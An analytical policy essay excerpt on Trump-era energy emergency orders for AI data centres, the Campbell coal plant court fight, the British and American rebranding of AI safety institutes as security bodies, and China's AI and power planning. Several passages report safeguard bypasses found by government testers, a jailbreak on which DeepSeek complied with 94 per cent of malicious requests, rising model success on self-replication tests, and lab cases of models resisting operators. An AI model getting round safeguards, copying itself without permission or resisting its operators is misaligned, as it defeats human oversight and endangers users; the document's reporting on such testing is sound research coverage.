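The ban could temporarily worsen the shortage described in the April determination. If American factories cannot make enough transformers, excluding some foreign ones leaves utilities with fewer until the factories expand. Trump partly allowed for this by letting Wright approve trusted suppliers in advance. Wright must also consider whether secure replacements are available before he orders a utility to remove equipment it already uses.

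### Old coal plants and the courts

The administration has used a different emergency power to keep old power plants open. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order a plant to run during an emergency, usually for up to 90 days at a time. Since May 2025 Wright has used it to keep coal plants available that their owners planned to retire. Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026) lists plants in Washington state, Indiana, Michigan and Colorado. AP's *Federal court rejects Trump order keeping Michigan coal plant open* (2026) adds a coal plant in Florida and an oil and gas plant in Pennsylvania.

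The main test case was the 64-year-old J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan. Its owner, Consumers Energy, had spent several years planning to close it and replace its output. State regulators and the regional grid operator approved the plan. They found that the replacements would be reliable, cheaper and less polluting, and would more than make up for the lost power, according to the D.C. Circuit's *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026).

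Wright disagreed about the risk. The Department of Energy's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026) records his August 2025 finding that parts of the Midwest faced an emergency because of "a shortage of electric energy, a shortage of facilities" for generating it, and other causes. One reasonable argument for caution is that a company can close a plant next year if demand turns out lower than expected, but it cannot easily reopen one that it has dismantled. A plan made several years ago may also have assumed much less growth from data centres, though it is disputed whether that growth will arrive.

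Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and several environmental groups sued the department. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration leans on coal power plants to address rising energy demand*, the Michigan attorney general's office argued that the department had never before delayed a plant's retirement without a request from its utility or a local government body. On 11 September 2026 a three-judge panel unanimously ruled that Wright had exceeded his authority. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that section 202(c) was "a narrow, last-resort backstop" for situations that need immediate action from the federal government rather than from the states, which normally plan electricity supply. The court added that the department's reading of "emergency" also "invites frequent federal interventions", as quoted in Howland (2026), *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement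 as overstep*.

A group of states led by West Virginia asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling limited the department "at a hard moment for the grid", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*. The court rejected the department's own attempt to overturn the decision, Howland (2026) reported on 8 December in *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision*.

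The Campbell coal plant in Michigan stayed open after judges struck down an earlier order, and the Energy Department issued a seventh order in November. By then Consumers Energy had spent more than $300 million on keeping the plant running, according to Walton (2026), in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*. Customers across the Midwest must cover the bill even if a court overturns the orders, according to Danis (2026), in *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act*. Danis is not neutral, having written a brief supporting the states, but this rule does weaken the practical effect of winning in court.

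The Campbell ruling concerned the word "emergency" in the Federal Power Act, so it leaves Trump's January 2025 declaration in place. Another group of states has challenged the declaration directly, and in October 2026 a federal judge in Washington state was considering the administration's request to dismiss that case. The judge wondered how courts should handle "a single executive directive that sets in motion hundreds of agency decisions", according to Law360's *States' Suit Over Trump Energy EO Sparks Broader Questions*.

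### Which measures name AI

| Measure | Date | Legal basis | Does the text name AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy emergency (Order 14156) | January 2025 | National Emergencies Act | No, only "the next generation of technology" |
| Dominance Council | February 2025 | President's general authority | Yes, as one aim among several |
| Reactors for national security (Order 14299) | May 2025 | President's general authority | Yes, with some data centres as defence facilities |
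| Renewal of the emergency | January 2026 | National Emergencies Act | No, only "technological innovation" |
| Grid equipment and large-scale infrastructure determinations | April 2026 | DPA, section 303 | No |
| Foreign grid equipment (Order 14420) | August 2026 | International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Yes, as a reason why grid failures matter more |

The energy emergency and the two determinations rest only on energy and defence. One likely reason is that a shortage of "energy" can justify a pipeline, a refinery or a coal terminal, while a shortage of electricity for AI could not easily justify any of them. As a result, the argument about a race with China has mattered more in speeches than in law. The Campbell judges, for example, ruled on a claimed shortage of electricity in the Midwest and did not have to decide whether such a race is an emergency.

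None of these measures addresses catastrophic risk from AI. Order 14420 uses the word "catastrophic" to describe the effects of a failure or sabotage of the grid. Rules about AI models would be unusual in an energy order, but Biden's data centre order had made the use of federal land conditional on model testing. Trump's reactor order offers federal land and fuel for AI without a similar condition.

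### Burgum's case, and the missing wind and solar

Burgum has argued that the AI race requires an energy emergency. The Washington Times (2025) reported him as saying that the United States had the better technology but "China is winning on electricity". He wanted to map and mine the country's resources "because we got to build AI data centers". He argued that more domestic energy would win the AI race, keep cities supplied, make the grid more secure and reduce dependence on imports. He added that the country's weak position relative to China would be a serious concern in a war.

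Burgum also proposed that the federal government insure investors in fossil fuel and mining projects, repaying their lost capital if a future president cancelled a project by executive order. A guarantee that extends into future presidencies is an odd response to an emergency, which is supposed to be temporary. But power plants last for decades, and few investors will build one if they expect the next president to shut it down.

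The case is strongest on reliability. A company that has spent billions of dollars on chips wants to run them day and night, including when other demand peaks. Burgum is right that a country cannot run more data centres than it can reliably supply with power.

The January 2025 order excludes new wind and solar farms from its emergency measures for generation, even though they could help reduce the shortage it describes. It defines energy as oil, natural gas, coal, uranium, biofuels, geothermal heat, flowing water and critical minerals, along with products made from oil and gas, and it defines generation as using "energy" to produce electricity.

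The administration replies that these sources are intermittent. Trump described the country's supply as "inadequate and intermittent" in the order, and repeated the phrase in the large-scale infrastructure determination. The Federation of American Scientists took this as a sign that wind and solar would probably be ineligible for DPA support.

The reply has merit. A solar farm in a good location averages roughly a quarter of its maximum output over a year. To match the annual consumption of a 0.7 GW data centre, a developer would need about 2.8 GW of panels, which would supply nothing at night. A gigawatt of solar is therefore much less useful than a gigawatt of gas to an operator preparing for a winter evening.

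Solar power's intermittency is a reason to count it for less, not to ignore it. Panels help on hot afternoons, when air conditioning pushes demand up, and batteries can store some of their output for the evening. Biden's hour-by-hour condition on clean power was one way of dealing with intermittency. Trump's definition is also a poor test of reliability, because it includes crude oil, which produces very little American electricity, and critical minerals, which produce none. The DPA is broader and already treats renewable energy as a national defence priority, as the law professor Dan Farber points out in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* (2026).

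The administration also tried to stop wind projects. The Pentagon halted work on them until August 2026, when a judge nominated by Trump ordered it to end the freeze. *Trump-nominated judge orders Pentagon to end halt on wind projects* (Patteson, 2026) described the halt as part of a government-wide attempt to block wind power on land and at sea. Intermittency might explain why officials would refuse to subsidise a wind farm, but not why a government that calls its energy supply "far too inadequate" would prevent a company from building one.

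## The shift from AI safety to AI security in 2025

Trump's energy orders did not address the dangers of AI itself. In the same months, American and British officials changed how they talked about those dangers, mainly by replacing the word "safety" with "security". The two words overlap, but officials and engineers usually use "safety" for preventing a system from doing harm, including by accident, and "security" for protecting against someone hostile. Both terms cover a model that helps a terrorist make a virus, but a model that ignores its operators' instructions, with no enemy involved, is a safety problem.

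### Vance's speech in Paris

Britain called the first international AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the AI Safety Summit, but France called the third, held in Paris in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, told the delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety.

The vice president said that American AI would remain the world's standard, that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that AI must be free of ideological bias, and that American workers should gain from it. He also warned that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda. His examples of cheap, subsidised exports were CCTV and 5G equipment, which most of his audience would have associated with Chinese companies, though he did not name China.

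In his best-known line, US Vice President JD Vance connected AI policy to electricity, saying that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about ..." but by building things, from reliable power plants to chip factories. He complained that some friendly countries were pushing reliable power sources off their grids.

Vance argued that the loudest demands for regulation often came from companies that already led the market, and that governments should ask whether a safety rule would help the public or the company. This suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can afford lawyers that a start-up can't. It justifies looking closely at what a rule costs, but it doesn't show whether the danger the rule addresses is real.

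Near the end of his speech, Vance described holding a sabre that had belonged to Lafayette, the French general who fought in the American Revolution. He compared AI to such weapons, which he said are dangerous in the wrong hands but tools for liberty in the right ones. The comparison works for misuse but fits loss of control poorly, since a sabre does nothing until somebody picks it up. Vance did add that concerns about safety do not all "go out the window", but that "focus matters".

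The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described the speech as a sign of a widening "three-way rift" over AI. Gregory Allen, who runs AI research at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told Shivaram (2025) that overregulation was a fair concern, but that abandoning safety and security altogether could let China take the lead on them. A supporter of the race argument might accept this objection.

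### Two institutes with new names

Three days after the speech, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed his country's AI Safety Institute. The United States renamed its own in June.

| | Britain, February 2025 | United States, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New name | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| Risks named | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, crime, loss of human control | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, backdoors in rivals' models |
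| Risks left out | Bias, freedom of speech | Loss of human control |
| New emphasis | Criminal misuse, models from any country | Comparing American and rival AI, opposing foreign regulation |
| Power to block a model | None | None |

In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle warned of dangers to the British public, its way of life, and the country's "sovereignty and stability". This is close to a standard securitising move, except that he asked for no exceptional power. He promised that the institute's tests would not be a barrier to selling a product in Britain.

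How much changed in Britain is disputed. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* reported that the institute would drop its focus on bias, free speech and "the risks of AI" and turn to cybersecurity and crime. The claim about "the risks of AI" overstates the change. In Munich, Kyle said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and that his scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) repeated in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. Bias did leave the institute's remit, and the letter assigned it to other programmes in his department.

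The misreading is understandable because the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* explained the new name by listing weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and did not mention loss of control. It also quoted Kyle as saying the institute's work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, as saying the focus had been on security from the start.

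One drawback of the new approach was secrecy. Kyle said that Britain could not publicly discuss the results of its tests on models from around the world, but would share them with allies. There is a good case for withholding details that would help someone build a weapon, but a weaker one for not telling the public that a model failed.

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, raised a related concern in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025). She welcomed signs that the British institute might examine military uses of AI, but warned that scrutiny "under the banner of security" could be superficial and clear systems before they were ready. She also wanted evaluators insulated from industry partnerships. The government had announced the institute's renaming alongside a partnership with Anthropic, one of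 the companies whose models the institute tests. A different unit made that deal, but the government may still hesitate to publish bad news about the product of a company it hopes will improve public services.

The American change went further. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He objected to how his predecessors had used the security label but kept it himself, promising that commercial AI would remain secure by "our national security standards". The word "safety" appears in the statement only as part of the institute's old name.

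Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". A tester can demonstrate that a model helps with a known kind of cyberattack, but much of the concern about losing control of AI is about systems that nobody has built yet, whose risks are much harder to demonstrate. A broad reading of "demonstrable" would cover some of this concern, since it would include laboratory tests in which a model resists its operators.

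MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute’s core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie is mostly right about testing, since CAISI kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its work on weapons and cyberattacks. But Commerce Secretary Lutnick also asked it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and to ensure American dominance of international standards. These duties support Carvao's reading and create a conflict of interest, because CAISI must look for dangers in American models while defending those models against foreign regulators.

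### The AI Action Plan and faster permits

The Action Plan of July 2025 turned Vance's themes into a programme of more than 90 policy actions under three headings: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The White House justified seeking dominance mainly on economic grounds, arguing that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It compared the contest to the space race but did not define an equivalent to the Moon landing that would count as winning, so it is hard to say when the urgency could end.

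On innovation, the White House told agencies to find and remove rules that hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI regulations when awarding some federal money. It encouraged companies to release models whose weights anyone can download, and wanted the civil service and armed forces to use more AI. On diplomacy and security, it proposed selling complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies, and enforcing chip controls against rivals more strictly.

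In the infrastructure part, the White House proposed to stop power plants from closing early, get more out of existing transmission lines, and connect reliable sources faster, including geothermal energy, nuclear fission and fusion. It also wanted electricity markets to reward plants that keep the grid stable. These proposals rest on the view of reliability that Burgum used to defend the energy emergency, and they leave out wind and solar power.

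Executive Order 14318, which Trump signed the same day, deals with permits for data centres. It covers projects that need more than 100 megawatts or whose sponsor commits at least $500 million, along with the transmission lines, gas turbines, and coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment that serve them.

The order mainly targeted environmental review. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, a federal agency must study the effects of a "major federal action" before it goes ahead. Trump told agencies to look for categories of data centre work that they could exempt, and to presume that federal aid worth less than half of a project's cost does not make it a federal action. For example, $900 million in federal loans for a $2 billion data centre would not normally trigger a review on their own. The developer might still need a federal permit, for instance to fill a wetland, but the order told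 officials to speed those up too. It also opened more federal land to data centres, including military sites.

None of this involved emergency powers, so it counts as securitisation only in the looser sense. Its practical effect depends on how many projects are waiting for permits rather than equipment.

### What the plan does about dangerous AI

It would be wrong to say that the Action Plan ignores dangerous capabilities. Its authors proposed several measures:

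- CAISI would test frontier models, with their developers' cooperation, for national security risks such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It would also examine Chinese models.
- The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would lead a programme on interpretability (working out why a model behaves as it does), control of AI systems and resistance to attack.
- Institutions with federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences and verify their customers. The government would enforce this, and suppliers would share information about suspicious buyers.
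- Agencies would add AI failures to their plans for responding to cyber incidents.
- The government would set security standards for data centres that handle military and intelligence work.

The DNA rule is the firmest of these because it would impose a requirement, but it applies to laboratories and their suppliers, not to AI companies. The plan does not require developers to show that they can control a model before releasing it.

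In making the case for interpretability research, the White House conceded that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood". It said this makes them hard to use in defence and other fields where lives are at stake. Commanders have a practical reason not to deploy a model whose behaviour they can't predict. This concern differs from the fear that a system might escape control, but it could justify funding much of the same research.

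### The Genesis Mission

Trump signed Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, on 24 November 2025. He told the Energy Department to combine its national laboratories' supercomputers with AI models and the government's scientific data in a single platform. Scientists would train models on the data, and AI agents would test hypotheses and automate experiments. The department had 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and critical materials, and 270 days to show the platform working on at least one of them.

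According to the order, the country needs an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", which built the first atomic bombs. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had made the same comparison since early 2025. In the order, the comparison served to justify the tight schedule, pooling data that many agencies had kept separately, and working closely with private AI companies. It also helped explain why the Energy Department should be in charge, since its laboratories grew out of the bomb project.

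Trump's order did not give Genesis the wartime resources of the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion in 1940s dollars and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. The order created no emergency powers and depended on whatever funds Congress made available. Genesis also has a broader aim. The Manhattan Project sought to build a bomb, and finishing second could have been disastrous, whereas Genesis covers many kinds of research, including work on things like better batteries that are still useful to the country that discovers them second.

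Before the first nuclear test, Manhattan Project physicists calculated whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it could not. The order leaves out this part of the project's history too. The order's precautions, such as cybersecurity standards and user vetting, are mostly aimed at theft and foreign access.

### Does deregulation make a country more secure?

The most developed critique of this view is *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, which the law professor Gilad Abiri first published in August 2025. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that gaining a month of speed helps national security more than any reduction in risk from oversight. He argues that when officials equate leading in AI with national security, they turn an ordinary choice among rules into a question of national survival, and leniency looks like the only patriotic answer.

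Much of Abiri's evidence for this comes from companies' responses to the government's request for advice on the Action Plan in early 2025. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. It argued that state AI laws could weaken national security and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models, and said that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". Anthropic warned that a lack of energy could force American developers to move abroad, where authoritarian governments were already courting them.

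These submissions are hard to reconcile with Vance's theory that market leaders want regulation to keep out competitors, because two of the leaders wanted less of it. Anthropic and OpenAI did, however, want the government to work with them on security and to be able to assess powerful models quickly. The submissions show that companies found the security argument useful, but not that it works. It seems to have persuaded the White House more than Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, whose supporters said that America would otherwise lose to China, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

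Abiri then argues that even if everyone accepted the race, deregulation would deliver security only if three assumptions held: a lead lasts, rules slow companies down considerably, and getting there first adds more security than it takes away.

The paper cites a public ranking in which users compare models' answers. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one there fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On MATH, a test of mathematical problems, the gap fell from 24.3 points to 1.6 in a year. Both gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times China's computing capacity for AI and nearly twelve times its private investment. The test scores are weaker evidence than the ranking, because gaps shrink automatically as models approach full marks. All the figures date from 2025 or earlier.

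Abiri argues that if an advantage lasts only months, it isn't worth giving up safeguards for. But with a lead that short, a rule that delays a release by six months could eliminate it.

A lot depends on how much rules slow companies down. Abiri gives examples from other industries where good rules coincided with speed. The US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process and funded it through fees. British financial firms that tested products under a regulator's supervision got authorised 40 per cent faster. The paper's evidence on AI is weaker. One source it cites as an early sign from AI regulation is a survey of investors about digital assets, which are mostly cryptocurrencies. Its best example from China is Baidu, a search company that had to wait roughly six months to release its chatbot while regulators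 assessed it. This refutes the idea that Chinese developers work without rules, but it also shows that rules can cause a serious delay.

Abiri considers the third assumption over three periods. In the near term, deregulation removes checks on cyberattacks and AI-generated propaganda. In the medium term, it lets small groups get help with biological weapons more easily. In the long term, competition pushes developers to deploy systems they can't control. This last claim is about racing itself, and it became central to the debate of September 2026. The point about biological weapons is the strongest because it needs no assumption about China's intentions. A model that an American company releases without safeguards is also available to America's enemies. But the point is weaker against the Action Plan in particular, which proposed screening DNA orders and testing models for this danger.

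### Who decides how safe is safe enough?

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) develops Khlaaf's argument more fully. It draws on the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the study of risk. Starr distinguished the job of experts, who estimate how likely a system is to cause harm, from that of society, which decides through its elected representatives and regulators how much harm it will accept. The risk threshold is the level of risk above which somebody must act. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, and a design target far below it.

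Engineers can then check a system against such a number. On a common industrial scale, a safety device at the highest level may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Engineers also write a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI has no thresholds of this kind, and that companies have set their own instead. They call this "safety revisionism". AI laboratories have borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" but apply them more loosely, for example to a promise that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without specifying what probability would be unacceptable. Talk of an arms race with China then makes the looser standard seem reasonable. They find this ironic because the United States set its nuclear standards during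 a real arms race.

The paper blames both the AI safety movement and the security establishment, so it is an unusual source of support for anyone who simply wants the old institutes back. It argues that the movement separated the word "safety" from its ordinary meaning by using it for speculative dangers, which let Vance dismiss it as hand-wringing. The reliable power plants that Vance called for in the same sentence depend on safety engineering.

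Khlaaf and Myers West are mainly concerned about military use. The US Navy's chief information officer advised against using commercial language models in operations because of their "inherent security vulnerabilities". A Pentagon task force nevertheless evaluated such models for their general capabilities, and the department then set up a unit for rapid experiments with them. Khlaaf and Myers West say that Britain's AI Security Institute takes a similar approach. They contrast this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular design for particular conditions rather than vehicles in general. They also report that Israel's armed forces used language models to transcribe and translate intercepted messages in Gaza and to help pick targets, although such models are known to be inaccurate in Arabic.

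The argument is convincing for a targeting system, which has a defined job and a record of errors that engineers can count, but less so for a model that millions of people use for anything they like. Nobody knows how often such a model would help someone start an epidemic, and waiting for enough cases to calculate a rate would mean allowing the harm that the assessment is meant to prevent. Testing what a model can do is a crude substitute for a safety case, but for some risks it may be the only early evidence available.

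### What the institutes have done since

Defenders of the change can reply that security agencies have what a small safety institute lacks: specialists who know how real attackers work, access to classified intelligence, and funding that legislators seldom refuse. A civilian scientist who asks a model about nerve agents may not be allowed to know which parts of the answer matter. Kyle linked his institute to the defence ministry's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, and Lutnick told CAISI to work with the Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies. *AI Security Institute*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, as the British institute's interim director.

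The reply is stronger on expertise than on money, at least in Britain. The British government gave the body that became its institute £100 million in 2023, when its focus was still safety, and Kyle boasted in Munich that Britain already had the world's largest government team of its kind. The American institute fits the reply better, since Congress gave it only about $10 million for 2024. But it too had set up a joint task force with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies under its old name, in November 2024. Neither country had to drop the word "safety" to get access to secrets.

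The British institute's work since then is evidence against the fear that security would displace everything else. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control and in line with what people want. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers chemistry, biology and cyberattacks, but also whether models could copy themselves to other computers without permission. On simplified tests of the skills this would take, models' success rate rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. The report also includes a survey on how many Britons use AI for emotional support, a topic with little connection to national security.

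The same report also gives the critics some support. The institute's testers found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined, though on some newer models this took hours instead of minutes. The companies had released those systems anyway, as they were entitled to do. The institute did not name most of the models it described, so buyers could not use the report to avoid the weakest ones. It also did not say what level of risk would be too high, the gap Khlaaf and Myers West had identified.

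CAISI's best-known early publication, from September 2025, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones and found that DeepSeek's were behind on performance and security. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The results are useful evidence of a real weakness, but they are also what one would expect from an institute ordered to assess rivals and promote American technology. Lutnick presented them as proof that American AI was ahead.

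CAISI also looked for faults in American systems. OpenAI reported in the same month that CAISI had found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which an attacker could have combined to take over a user's session, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. Voluntary testing worked well in this case because the company wanted the vulnerabilities fixed as much as the government did. The case is weak evidence of how well such testing works when a fix would delay a profitable release, a question that became more pressing when the US government began its own checks on frontier models in 2026.

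On 21 July 2026 the British government announced that it would abolish the technology ministry and move AI policy to the Cabinet Office, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). The AI Security Institute moved there too, and the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* also describes a new AI Taskforce to pursue growth and public service reform. Being closer to the prime minister could give the institute's warnings more weight, or put them in more direct competition with the case for growth. The institute's mission, as stated on the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page, is now to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", with no mention of crime or national security.

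## China's plans for AI and electricity

The American case for building AI fast depends partly on China's aims. Much of the American worry stems from the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which China's cabinet, the State Council, issued in July 2017. Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, lead the world in some areas by 2025, and become the main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

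American fears of losing an AI race to China began that year, according to Transformer. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the defence contractor Booz Allen and a Washington think tank described a contest at least as consequential as the space race. China's State Council had already called AI "a new focus of international competition" and written that developed countries were pursuing it to become more competitive and protect their national security. But the State Council's numerical targets were commercial, including a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time) by 2030, and it set no target for AI beyond human ability.

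### "AI Plus" and the five-year plan

Since then, China's main AI policy has focused on adoption. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" guidelines for bringing AI into research, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. It wanted adoption of the newest smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* ("Research report on AI safety governance", 2026), from the state research institute CAICT, describes the policy as a "flywheel" in which innovation leads to use and use leads to more innovation.

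In its October 2025 recommendations for the current five-year plan (2026 to 2030), the Communist Party's Central Committee called for AI Plus across the economy and for China to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications. Yu Xiaohui (2026), the president of CAICT, explained the thinking in *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* ("accurately grasping the frontier and competitive landscape of AI"), an article in the Party's main theory journal, *Qiushi*. Yu called AI essential to "winning strategic initiative" and to the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation", and wrote that leading Chinese companies can often match and overtake a key technology within one or two generations of models.

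In its recommendations, the Central Committee used its most urgent language for supplies, asking for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, basic software and a few other fields. This is the closest the recommendations come to securitisation in the strict sense, and the danger behind it is dependence on foreign suppliers. President Xi Jinping made a similar connection in April 2025, when he called on the country to "achieve self-reliance and strength" and secure a competitive edge in AI. Wong (2025) points out in *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative centred on the US and China* that Xi did not name the United States. American export controls on chips had nonetheless made it fairly obvious that he had American suppliers in mind.

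China also cited national security when it blocked Meta's attempt to buy Manus, an AI start-up founded by Chinese engineers, according to *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race?*, a New York Times report from May 2026 republished by News Times.

### Moving the computing to the power

Most of China's internet users live in the east, while cheap land and energy are in the west. In response, the government outlined a project called Eastern Data, Western Computing in May 2021. In 2022 it approved eight computing hubs, including hubs in the western and northern regions of Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia.

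The project divides work by how quickly users need a response. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip between Shanghai and a site 2,000 kilometres away takes at least 20 milliseconds. That delay doesn't affect a training run that lasts several weeks, but it could matter for a stock exchange or a car. Planners therefore want training and data storage in the west, and the most time-sensitive services near their users.

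Beijing Review's *The Race to Power AI* (2026) says that building and running a data centre in western China costs 50 to 70 per cent as much as in the east. Beijing Review is a state magazine for foreign readers, so the article is best read as the official position. It presents central coordination of computing and energy as China's main strength. It also says that western regions received "a large proportion" of the computing capacity added between 2021 and 2025, but gives no figure.

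Since 2023 the government has told officials to plan computing and electricity together, which means planning data centre sites and power lines at the same time and scheduling some computing for hours when wind and solar output is high. In December 2023 the government set a target for new data centres in the hubs to get more than 80 per cent of their electricity from green sources by the end of 2025.

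Coal still supplies about 70 per cent of the electricity that China's data centres use, according to International Energy Agency figures quoted in Beijing Review. This figure is more credible than the magazine's praise for central planning because it reflects poorly on the government. The hubs may still have met their target, which covered only new sites and let companies count certificates for green power produced elsewhere. Biden's hour-by-hour rule for federal land would have ruled out this accounting.

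China did not need an emergency declaration for any of this. The state owns the grid companies and most large power producers, and it approves major lines and plants itself. Trump had to look for exceptional powers to speed up work that Chinese officials can order through ordinary planning, so the lack of a declaration in China is a poor measure of how important its leaders think electricity is.

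### Electricity in the two countries

China uses about two and a half times as much electricity as the United States and is adding capacity about ten times as fast. Both countries generate nearly all the electricity they use. The rounded figures below come from the two governments' energy agencies for total use and new capacity, and from the International Energy Agency's 2025 study of energy and AI for data centres.

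| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used, 2025 | 10,400 TWh | 4,200 TWh |
| Growth in use, 2025 | 5 per cent | 2 to 3 per cent |
| Generating capacity added, 2025 | More than 500 GW | Just over 50 GW |
| Data centre use, 2024 | 100 TWh | 180 TWh |
| Data centres' share of all electricity, 2024 | 1 per cent | 4 per cent |
| Projected increase in data centre use, 2024 to 2030 | 175 TWh | 240 TWh |

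The tenfold gap in new capacity overstates China's advantage, because intermittent wind and solar power made up about four-fifths of China's new capacity. Growth in electricity consumption is a better measure. Chinese consumption rose by about 500 TWh in 2025, equivalent to the output of 57 GW of generating capacity running day and night.

Data centres worldwide used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to Beijing Review. China's total electricity use grew by more than that in one year. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, Zhou Li's 2026 essay on AI's development and global order, cites a lower estimate of 447 TWh from the consultancy Gartner. At its 2025 rate of growth, China would need about four months to add the electricity that its data centres are projected to need by 2030. The United States would need more than two years.

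These figures support Interior Secretary Burgum's claim that China is "winning on electricity". They don't show that any particular Chinese data centre has enough power, because a site near Shanghai can't use surplus electricity from Gansu without transmission lines connecting them.

### Why chips limit China more

A data centre needs both chips and electricity, so the scarcer of the two limits how much computing it can do. Suppose one country has 2 million AI chips but only enough available power for 1.5 million, while another has 1 million equally good chips and enough power for 20 million. The first can run 1.5 million chips and the second 1 million. A new power plant would let the first country run more chips immediately, but it would not help the second, which already has spare power.

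The United States increasingly resembles the first country, and China the second. Zhou reports a common view in the industry that the hard limit on AI's expansion is now electricity rather than chips. That may be right for companies that can buy as many of Nvidia's best chips as they can afford, but it is much less convincing for Chinese companies, which can't buy those chips freely.

A recent deal shows the scale of the difference. Around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the US Commerce Department approved about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, a chip less advanced than the company's best. Each could buy up to 75,000, according to Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai. If all ten bought the maximum, and each chip drew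 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the cooling:

- Power: 750,000 × 1.4 kW = 1.05 GW.
- Energy over a year of constant use: 1.05 GW × 8,760 hours = 9.2 TWh.

The chips would have been a major addition to China's computing capacity, but would have used less than 0.1 per cent of the country's electricity.

Nvidia had not delivered any of the chips when the Fudan centre published its analysis in late May. American rules gave the US government a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering and hidden "backdoors". Trump expressed the same fear about Chinese hardware in his August order on grid equipment. The Fudan centre thinks Beijing is unlikely to build critical computing infrastructure on foreign supply chains it considers "unstable, uncontrollable or insecure".

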